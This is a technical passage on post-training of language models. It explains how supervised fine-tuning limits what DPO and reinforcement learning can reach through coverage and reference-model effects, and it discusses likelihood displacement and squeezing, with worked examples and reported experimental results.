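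Reward variance can't explain this result directly, because DPO doesn't sample answers during training. To see what was going wrong, Raghavendra and colleagues hand-checked 50 answers to GSM8K questions for a correct result, any step-by-step reasoning, and the exact format the prompt asked for. The base model often replied with a single phrase, even when told to work in steps. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it attempted more steps, but it didn't reliably follow the format and its results hardly improved. When 1,000 of the 10,000 examples were moved to SFT, the model followed the format and solved many more problems.

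A question about the price of a pair of boots shows the difference. The correct answer was $104. The base model answered $200. The DPO-only model wrote the same irrelevant line five times and gave no answer. After SFT on 1,000 examples, the model set out its steps correctly but subtracted where it should have added, and got $94. With DPO after SFT, it got $104. Across the 50 answers, the average length was also closer to the training data's 457 characters after SFT and DPO (446) than after DPO alone (568).

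Raghavendra and colleagues suggest this happens because step-by-step answers differ too much from what the base model writes, and DPO penalises that difference when the base model is also the reference. They tested this by lowering β, which weakens the penalty, and mathematics scores rose slightly. If the penalty were the whole problem, a lower β should have helped more.

Where the pairs came from may explain some of the rest. For mathematics, the compared answers came from a Llama 3.1 model already fine-tuned on 1,000 worked solutions, and GPT-4o scored them for correctness and format. A Llama model with 1,000 SFT examples trained on answers much like its own, while the base model trained on answers it would rarely have written. The experiment therefore measures both the value of SFT and how well the pairs match the starting model. Pairs from the base model would have separated these effects,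 but its one-phrase replies might have left little to compare.

The source of preferences also varied by task: human comparisons for summarisation, ratings for helpfulness, and GPT-4o's scores for mathematics. The basic pattern held for KTO too, a related method that learns from answers individually marked good or bad.

These budgets treat a demonstration and a comparison as equal in cost, though their costs often differ. With GPT-4o as the annotator, a mathematics demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. Raghavendra and colleagues also recalculated their mathematics and instruction-following results with the cost of a demonstration ranging from one-fifth to ten times that of a comparison. After some SFT, further money was usually better spent on comparisons, except when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper.

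## How the supervised model limits what preference training can reach

Starting preference training from the supervised model limits the policies it can reach. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy depends on the probability the supervised model gave each answer. Removing the penalty lifts that restriction, but the policy still learns from its own samples, so it can't learn from an answer it never generates.

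### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the penalised objective asks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the standard device for a constraint of this kind. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

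$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every answer, solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales them to sum to one. The scaling factor $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation, but it cancels in the derivation of DPO. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived related results in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), research on language models largely rediscovered this form.

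The objective can also be rewritten, as in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), as

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, so maximising the objective means bringing the policy as close as possible to $\pi^*$. The reference model, the reward and β together determine $\pi^*$.

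A prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C. The supervised model nearly always gives A, which has the lowest reward, and almost never gives C, which has the highest.

| Answer | Reward | SFT probability | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.900 | 0.757 | 0.035 |
| B | 1 | 0.099 | 0.226 | 0.108 |
| C | 3 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.857 |

With β = 1, C's three-point lead over A multiplies its odds against A by 20, but the SFT model made A 900 times as likely as C. Even perfect training would therefore leave a policy that gives A, the worst answer, three times in four. With β = 0.3, the same lead multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which makes C by far the most likely answer. If SFT had left C with a probability of one in a million, C would end near 0.6% even at β = 0.3.

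A lower β can make up for a very low starting probability. In this example, C becomes the most probable answer once β falls below about 0.43. If C's starting probability were a thousand times lower, at one in a million, β would have to be about 2.5 times smaller, below about 0.17. C would be ruled out at every β only if its starting probability were exactly zero, which softmax never produces.

### Answers that never turn up

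The formula gives the end point of ideal training, but actual training has to find C by sampling. If C has probability 0.001, a group of eight samples contains it about 0.8% of the time. If the probability is one in a million, about one group in 125,000 contains it. Lowering β doesn't improve these odds at the start, because the policy begins as a copy of the supervised model.

Theorists call the probability that a model gives to good answers its coverage, and they have several ways of measuring it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, use the expected number of samples needed to find a best answer, averaged over prompts:

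$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of answers with the highest reward. Smaller values are better. The supervised model in the example has a value of 1,000. A few hard prompts can dominate the average: if 999 prompts need two samples each and one needs a million, it is about 1,002.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, instead take the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the best penalised policy and under the reference model:

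$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

At β = 0.3, this is 0.857/0.001 = 857 in the example. They proved that, in the worst case, an algorithm that can only sample from the model needs a number of samples at least proportional to the smaller of $C_{\text{cov}}$ and $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. This bound applies to computation, not feedback. When coverage is poor, an algorithm that deliberately looks for unfamiliar answers still has to generate many of them, but it can learn from relatively few reward labels. That could matter a good deal in RLHF, where human judgments are expensive. The proof covers a simplified policy with fixed features and one adjustable layer on top.

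Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how often a model makes a wanted answer far too rare. If $\pi_D$ is the distribution of the training data and $\hat\pi$ the trained model, then

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi) = P_{y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of the data's answers that the model produces at most $1/N$ as often as they appear in the data, so again smaller is better. They proved that good coverage in this sense is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They claim less for reinforcement learning, where researchers think some form of coverage is necessary but understand its role less well. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data kept improving during training while coverage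 sometimes got worse. This can happen because KL divergence averages the log of the ratio between the data's and the model's probabilities over all answers, whereas coverage depends on how many answers have a ratio of at least $N$. A falling loss during SFT therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is becoming a better starting point.

A model that starts with good coverage can lose it during reinforcement learning. In the three-answer example, eight samples contain B about 57% of the time, so B gains first. Once the policy's probabilities reach 10% for A, 89.9% for B and 0.1% for C, the plain policy gradient without a penalty raises B's internal score about 40 times as fast as C's. C's probability then falls, even though C has the highest reward and the average reward is still rising.

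Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse and prove that it can be severe. They construct a problem with one prompt, where the starting model needs at most about six samples on average to find a best answer. But plain policy-gradient training passes through a stage where the best answer has an exponentially small probability, and it then needs exponentially many steps to recover. The gradients are exact, so sampling error doesn't cause the collapse. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent it either, because the penalty's weight must be of order $\varepsilon$ for the policy to finish within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward, and a penalty that weak can't hold the policy back early in training. The proof covers a specially constructed problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real training.

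### Changing the starting probability on purpose

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the effect of coverage directly. They used SFT to set how often a model produced a particular film quotation, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the whole quotation.

| Starting model | Probability before | Probability after |
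|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, unaltered | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unaltered | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unaltered | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, after SFT towards the quotation | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, unaltered | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, after SFT towards the quotation | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The larger Qwen3-8B did worse than Qwen2-7B because it never produced the quotation. The team also trained four models to avoid the quotation, and after reinforcement learning all four still produced it 0.00% of the time. These cases show how strong the effect can be, but they don't establish its usual strength because ordinary SFT doesn't suppress particular answers so deliberately.

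The limit also depends on the reward. On one problem from the AIME mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 3.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 10.2% when it rewarded only the correct final answer, and to 92.2% when it gave partial credit for five intermediate results. Partial credit reinforces partly correct answers, so the policy doesn't have to find the whole solution at once. Clay and colleagues designed the partial credit for this one problem, and most developers couldn't do the same for a large training set. A reward model fitted to human preferences also gives graded scores, so RLHF may be less limited than training that rewards only correct final answers, provided that small improvements in the score lead towards a good answer.

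### How imitation makes answers more alike

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a single token to explain how ordinary SFT can reduce coverage. Suppose the model gives four candidate tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the example answer uses the third. The usual SFT loss, cross-entropy, pushes the third token's internal score up by 0.8 and the others down by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Training on "I like coffee" therefore also pushes down the score of "tea". The push ends only when the example's token has a probability of one.

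Suppose the data contain many answers to the same prompt, and 60% open with a definition and 40% with an example. The loss is lowest when the model opens its answers in the same proportions. If there is only one answer per prompt, the model minimises the loss by giving that answer every time. Real training stops well before this point, and different answers to similar prompts also preserve some variety, so how much variety the model loses has to be measured.

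In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning, and calculated the average distance between the vectors. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

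| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT reduced diversity more than any other stage in both supervised versions, but by different amounts. Think learned from the reasoning of just two teacher models. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, used data from more sources, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. More varied data seems to help, though the order of training also differed. The final models lost more variety in meaning than in wording, often saying much the same thing in different words. Letting Think answer without its usual reasoning didn't restore the variety.

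Li and colleagues found a much smaller effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained for three passes over about 61,000 examples. A similar measure of how much answers differ in meaning fell from 14.2 for the base model to 13.9 after SFT. The five worked examples in the base model's prompt may already have made its answers more alike. Think's SFT used about 2.3 million examples, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, and they suggest that a modest SFT run doesn't necessarily narrow the model much.

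### A loss that preserves more alternatives

Li and colleagues designed an alternative SFT loss called GEM, for Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization. At each position in an example answer, it works as follows:

1. The model computes its probabilities $f$ for the next token, as in ordinary SFT.
2. GEM makes a sharper copy $q$ of these probabilities by raising each to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling them to total one. The main experiments used $\tau$ = 0.7. (Li and colleagues call this setting β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)
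3. The loss pushes the score of the example's token up by one minus its probability in $q$, and pushes every other token's score down by that token's probability in $q$. Ordinary SFT uses $f$ for both.
4. The trainer updates the model, computes new probabilities and makes a new copy.

In the four-token example, $q$ is about 0.46, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.06. The least likely token loses 0.06 instead of 0.10, while the most likely loses 0.46 instead of 0.40. GEM takes more from the most likely wrong token and less from unlikely tokens, some of which may be useful elsewhere. The difference is bigger later, once the example's token has a probability of 0.9 and the others have 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Ordinary SFT still pushes the example's token up by 0.10, but GEM pushes it up by only 0.03. With $\tau$ = 1, GEM is the same as ordinary SFT. As $\tau$ approaches 0, GEM takes probability only from the most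 likely token, and stops as soon as the example's token becomes the most likely.

Given enough training examples, GEM learns a flatter version of the proportions in the data. With $\tau$ = 0.7, a 90/10 split becomes roughly 82/18. This is guaranteed only if the data gives every alternative some probability, and a dataset with one answer per prompt doesn't. On such a dataset, GEM slows the narrowing but doesn't remove its cause.

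After training on the same data, the GEM model's average entropy (its uncertainty about the next token) was 0.76, compared with 0.42 for ordinary SFT. Single answers from the two models were about equally good, but GEM did better when the best of several answers counted. When a reward model picked the best of 32 chat answers, the win rate against GPT-4 was 50.4% for GEM and 47.3% for ordinary SFT. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, pass@100 was 82.5% for GEM and 75.5% for ordinary SFT. Adding an entropy bonus to the ordinary loss worked badly because it raised the probability of nonsensical tokens. The main experiments didn't follow GEM with preference training, so they show that sampling from the GEM model can find better answers, but not that preference training then produces a better model.

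### Reinforcement learning with and without SFT

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared the results after reinforcement learning. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of text with plenty of mathematics, and saved checkpoints during the run. From each checkpoint, they ran SFT alone, reinforcement learning alone, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning, using the same questions. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct.

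On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, SFT raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Researchers call this sharpening, meaning that the model solves problems more reliably but doesn't find more solutions when given more attempts. Without SFT, reinforcement learning raised both measures. Bansal and colleagues suggest that after SFT the model has already seen solutions to the training questions, so reinforcement learning mostly refines those solutions instead of finding others.

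From about 10 billion tokens of pre-training onwards, the two routes performed about equally well on pass@1 and pass@32, so skipping SFT didn't produce a better model. Direct reinforcement learning had more room to raise pass@32 because SFT hadn't already raised it. It matched the longer pipeline without seeing any worked solutions, which suggests that the base model's coverage was good enough for these problems. On very early checkpoints, some runs failed altogether, and the team reported the ones that worked.

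The number of solutions per problem also mattered. The dataset has about 23 for each, but the main experiments used only one, as is typical of SFT datasets. When SFT used all of them, SFT alone beat both direct reinforcement learning and the full pipeline on pass@8 and pass@32, while the full pipeline was best on pass@1. SFT on varied solutions thus gave better coverage than the model's own exploration did.

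Direct reinforcement learning did less well on the harder MATH benchmark. It improved on the base checkpoints by 5 to 10 percentage points but always scored below the routes that included SFT, according to the team's blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026). Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pre-training let it match SFT. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised the scores but did not increase the gain from reinforcement learning.

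### Meta's lighter SFT for Llama 4

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (April 2025) described the same problem in much larger models. It reported that SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model", restricting exploration in the online reinforcement learning that follows and lowering accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. For Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion total parameters, Meta changed the order to light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. It used earlier Llama models to identify easy SFT examples and removed them, which cut the data by more than half. For Behemoth, which has nearly two trillion parameters, it removed 95% of the SFT data.

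Meta didn't publish an ablation, which would have changed one part of the recipe while keeping the rest fixed. It also moved DPO to the end, chose harder prompts for reinforcement learning and kept filtering them during training, so we can't tell from its results how much the smaller SFT set contributed. Cutting easy examples also changed both the mix and the amount of data. Meta's account is still evidence that a major developer saw the problem and changed its recipe. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), a smaller study of agents that navigate computer screens, found that reinforcement learning reached the highest reward when it followed one epoch of SFT rather than two to five.

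### Ways around the limit

Lowering β can help a rare answer become more likely, as the three-answer example shows. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a risk of doing so when rewards are 0 or 1. The ideal policy would remove all invalid answers and keep the valid ones in the proportions the starting model gave them, but a real model usually can't represent that distribution exactly. With a small β, even a slight gain in the share of valid answers outweighs closeness to the starting model, so training may favour a policy that repeats a few safe answers and drops rare ones. With a learned reward model, a low β also lets the policy move further from the answers on which the reward model is reliable.

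Huang and colleagues propose keeping the penalty strong but regularly replacing the reference model with the latest policy. In the three-answer example with β = 1, C's highest possible probability after one round is 1.7%. If each round reaches its optimum before the next begins, C's probability rises to 20%, 74% and 96% over the next three. For simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, they proved that the number of samples and steps needed with these resets depends on the starting model's coverage. However, the resets mean that the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the SFT model.

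Drawing more samples makes rare answers easier to find, but with diminishing returns. An answer with a probability of 0.001 appears at least once in 64 samples 6% of the time, and in 1,000 samples 63% of the time. In the Bansal team's tests, training with 5 samples per prompt and with 64 usually led to similar scores. This held even on questions that the base model answered correctly at most 8 times in 64, although its chance of answering most of these questions correctly was still well above zero.

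New demonstrations can supply answers that the model doesn't produce when sampled. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested three small models on artificial tasks and found that a model could carry out every step of a solution reliably and still not improve under reinforcement learning, because it never put the steps together. After a modest amount of SFT on complete solutions, the model succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

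Sun (2026), in *SignalReasoner*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on signal-processing problems with automatically checked answers. The best result was 39.1% with one epoch of SFT on 3,542 examples before reinforcement learning, and 34.9% without SFT. With GRPO, SFT made almost no difference (34.4% against 34.5%), and the gain appeared only with two newer algorithms. A stronger model had written the subject-specific demonstrations, so SFT also added knowledge that the runs without it lacked.

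SFT is also meant to narrow a model's answers somewhat, because some of a base model's varied answers are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers alone to find how much of the lost diversity came from correct answers. The share was only 38% on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, but 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. On GSM8K, Olmo 3 Think was right 93% of the time on one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, although both nearly always found a correct answer within 16 attempts.

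In creative writing, Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's diversity, but a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the diversity, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time because its reward did not cover story writing.

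## How the supervised reference model distorts direct preference optimisation

In DPO, the reference model affects how strongly each preference pair changes the policy. The loss depends on how far the policy's odds between the two answers have moved from the reference model's. A pair can therefore have a low loss while the policy still makes the rejected answer far more likely than the chosen one.

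### How much each pair counts

An answer pair's margin is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer. The policy and the reference model each have one:

$$\Delta_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ref}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}))$, and its gradient is

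$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)}_{\text{weight}}\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update, which is to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The weight, which sets the strength of the update, starts at 0.5, when the policy and the reference model are identical, and shrinks towards zero as the policy's margin rises above the reference model's. The weight depends only on the difference between the two margins, so it can be small even when the policy's own margin is negative.

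Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −80. Its margin is −20, which makes the rejected answer about 485 million times as likely. Such odds are less strange than they look, because an average difference of 0.2 per token adds up to 20 over a hundred tokens. With β = 0.1, training on this pair goes as follows:

| Policy's margin | Loss | Weight | How many times likelier the rejected answer is |
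|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (start) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 485 million |
| −10 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 22,000 |
| −5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 148 |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1 |

By the third row, the loss has fallen by 70% and the pair has lost nearly two thirds of its weight, but the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. A pair tied under the reference model would start with a weight of 0.5, about four times this pair's weight when it reaches a tie under the policy.

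Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) turned this into an exact condition in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. The policy ranks a pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta_{\text{ref}})$. For a reference margin of −20 the threshold is 0.13, and for −50 it is 0.007. The average loss over a dataset can therefore fall a long way while few rankings change.

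To some extent this follows from the objective, since the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's odds. Chen and colleagues show that if a share $\alpha$ of judges prefers the chosen answer, perfect training multiplies its odds against the rejected one by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. If three in four judges prefer it and β = 0.1, the multiplier is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. In the example above, even perfect training would leave the rejected answer 8,200 times as likely as the chosen one. Halving β to 0.05 would make the chosen answer about seven times as likely as the rejected one.

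### Ranking accuracy in 2024

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the chosen answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the open preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm's validation set, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly and Llama 2 7B Chat 40%. These figures partly reflect length, since every extra token lowers an answer's total probability and chosen answers are usually longer. With log-probabilities averaged over tokens, the two models scored 54% and 53%.

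The KL penalty explains little of this shortfall. Using the formula above, the team calculated that perfect training would have given both models a ranking accuracy of 97% or more at a typical β. They also trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. When Pythia's loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in loss came from widening the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly. The hardest pairs to learn were much longer than the easy ones, as one would expect if small differences per token add up.

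A model with low ranking accuracy can still write good answers, because the answers it generates may resemble neither answer in the pair. When GPT-4 judged the Pythia model's own answers during DPO, the model's win rate at first rose with ranking accuracy. Later, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising, even though the loss on test data was still improving. Chen and colleagues therefore don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Their results show that DPO mostly fails to produce the rankings its loss seems meant to produce, but they don't show that a method that ranks more pairs correctly will generate better answers.

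### Ignoring the reference when it favours the wrong answer

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call the early loss of weight "premature satisfaction". They measured how common the problem is on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from a language model. They tried three versions of Llama-3-8B as the reference: the base model, an SFT model, and one trained further with SimPO, a preference method without a reference model. Stronger references favoured the rejected answer less often, but even the SimPO model did so on about 45% of pairs. Yuan and colleagues used total log-probabilities, so some of these cases again reflect length.

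Their remedy, HyPO, replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})$. This treats the reference model as neutral on pairs where it favours the rejected answer and leaves other pairs unchanged. In the example, once the policy's margin reaches −5, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.18 and HyPO gives it 0.62. Under HyPO, the weight falls below 0.5 only after the policy ranks the pair correctly. The change adds almost nothing to training time.

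The table shows results for Llama-3-8B after SFT on UltraChat and preference training on UltraFeedback. Win rates are measured against a version of GPT-4, which is also the judge, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The length-controlled figure corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
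| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with an added SFT term | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| HyPO, with the SFT model as reference | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |
| SimPO | 30.7% | 26.2% | – |
| TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training | 31.8% | 30.2% | – |
| HyPO, with a stronger reference and an extra margin | 34.7% | 33.6% | – |

The fairest test of the idea compares the third row with the first, because those two runs shared the same SFT checkpoint and settings. In direct comparisons, HyPO's answers also beat DPO's 55.9% of the time. The version in the last row starts from a SimPO-trained reference and uses a margin 10 higher than HyPO otherwise would, so its advantage has several causes. The advertised average gain of 41.2% over DPO comes from this version. Without those additions, HyPO scored below TR-DPO on both measures and below SimPO on the length-controlled one.

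HyPO treats an unfavourable reference as neutral, which removes some protection against bad labels. If the judges chose the wrong answer and the SFT model was right to favour the other, HyPO pushes the model harder towards the mistake than DPO does. The fuller version also lost some mathematical ability. Its GSM8K score fell below the starting model's in all four main settings, from 74.8% to 70.3% in the worst case. DPO's score fell in three of the four.

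### How both answers can become less likely

The DPO loss contains only the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall even as both answers become less likely. Suppose the chosen answer's log-probability goes from −100 to −110 and the rejected one's from −105 to −130. The margin grows from 5 to 20 and the loss drops, but the chosen answer is now about 22,000 times less likely. Part of the update raises the chosen answer's probability, but both probabilities depend on the same parameters, so the part that lowers the rejected answer's probability can outweigh it.

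Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, such as a rewording of it, but a serious problem if the probability moves to answers with the opposite meaning.

Their explanation starts with the simplest case, one prompt and single-token answers. A language model turns the prompt into a vector $h$ and has a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$. The token's score before softmax is the inner product of $h$ and $W_z$. If only $h$ changes, a DPO update moves it in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. Each token's score then changes in proportion to the inner product of $W_z$ and that direction.

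Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" shows what can go wrong. In an invented two-dimensional case, let the first coordinate stand for agreement, and give the tokens these vectors:

| Token | Vector | Change in score per step | Probability before | Probability after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−1, 0) | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Never (rejected) | (−1.2, 0.5) | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
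| Yes | (1, 0) | +0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The update direction is "No" minus "Never", or (0.2, −0.5). The subtraction removes most of the negative meaning the two words share, and what remains points slightly towards agreement. The model learns the preference, with "No" going from 18 times as likely as "Never" to over 300 times as likely, but it now answers "Yes".

Razin and colleagues found the same effect in real models. Their prompts were questions about whether the model agrees with a statement. They ran one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, then trained with DPO on a single prompt. The probabilities below are averages over ten prompts at the point of the largest drop.

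| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |

The drop in the last row was the largest, but it was harmless because the probability went to other spellings of "yes". Similar drops occurred in base models that had not gone through SFT, so the supervised stage isn't the only cause.

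For longer answers, the vectors the model computes at each position matter too. Let $S_w$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer and $S_l$ the sum over the rejected one. The team's similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \|S_w\|^2$$

If $S_w$ is (3, 0), a rejected answer with $S_l$ = (4, 1) gives a score of 3, and one with $S_l$ = (1, 2) gives −6. The analysis predicts that pairs with higher scores cause larger drops in the chosen answer's likelihood. To test this, the team trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the size of the drop, and in the sets with the lowest scores the chosen answers became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the drops.

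Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of a set of unsafe prompts and used an automatic judge to mark refusals as preferable. They then ran DPO solely to make the model refuse. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and for Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled answers were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one, and much of that probability moved to compliant answers.

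### The squeezing effect

Probability can also leave the chosen answer because of softmax itself. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied what happens when training pushes one output down. With a step size of one, the output's score falls by one minus its probability, and every other output's score rises by its own probability. An output that is already likely therefore gains the most. The table applies one such step to four possible tokens:

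| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked distribution | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down D | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After pushing down A instead | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| Flatter distribution | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down D | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.003 |

In the peaked distribution, D starts with only 1% of the probability, yet pushing it down adds ten percentage points to A. Most of that gain comes from B and C, which the update didn't target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They proved, for a simple softmax classifier, that the output pushed down always loses probability and that the most likely of the others always gains. They also found that squeezing tends to be stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the output pushed down is already unlikely, and the table shows both tendencies.

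Both conditions are common when DPO follows SFT. Long SFT on one answer per prompt tends to produce a peaked model. Ren and Sutherland confirmed an earlier finding that the chosen answers' probabilities fall further during DPO after longer SFT. Off-policy rejected answers, such as those written by people or other models, are often answers the SFT model would hardly ever produce. Lowering their probability removes almost no bad behaviour and moves probability to whatever the model already favours, which may be neither answer in the pair. Ren and Sutherland tracked various answers resembling the chosen and rejected ones, and none became more likely during DPO. They suggest this shift could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

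The pull on the chosen answer can cancel the side effects of the push on the rejected one. This happens when the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text and every token has its own adjustable score, in which case the chosen token must gain probability. Once the answers have diverged, their tokens follow different text, so the side effects no longer cancel. How much squeezing remains depends on how strongly an update in one context affects the other, so the four-token example shows the mechanism but can't predict the size of the effect in a language model.

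### Remedies before DPO starts

Running SFT on the chosen answers before DPO makes them more likely under the reference model. This helps with answers the model would otherwise almost never write. Suppose DPO with β = 0.1 raises such an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a million, while the rejected answer's probability stays the same. The pair's weight in the DPO gradient has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.2, although the chosen answer is still too rare to appear in use. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) describes this problem for models that answer questions about images. Its method, OPA-DPO, collects the model's own answers, runs SFT on corrected versions of them, and then runs DPO.

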